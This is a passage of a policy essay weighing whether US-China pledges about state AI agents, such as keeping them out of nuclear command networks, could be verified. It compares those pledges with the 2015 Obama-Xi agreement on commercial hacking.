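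Critics can reasonably object that nobody could verify such promises. A state can keep an agent on an ordinary server and copy it in minutes, so inspectors can't count agents the way they count missile silos. The victim of an intrusion may also be unable to tell whether an agent or a person carried it out. An earlier agreement gives some grounds for this scepticism. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Such thefts seemed to decline for a time, but American officials later accused China of breaking the agreement.

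A declared limit can be useful even if neither side can inspect the other's software. If the United States had promised to keep its agents out of nuclear command networks and China found one there, China could point to a broken promise and would not have to argue about disputed thresholds. The United States could make a claim of accident more believable by warning China immediately and helping to remove the agent. The promise would also give American commanders a clear instruction before any crisis began.

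This reply is convincing when the victim can check its own systems, as it can to some extent with nuclear command networks. It is much weaker for promises about how a state trains its agents or who approves their missions, because neither leaves a reliable trace abroad. The nuclear pledge would be easier to check if it also covered human hackers, because the victim would not have to prove that the intruder was an agent. But governments that spy on each other's nuclear forces would find that broader pledge much harder to make.
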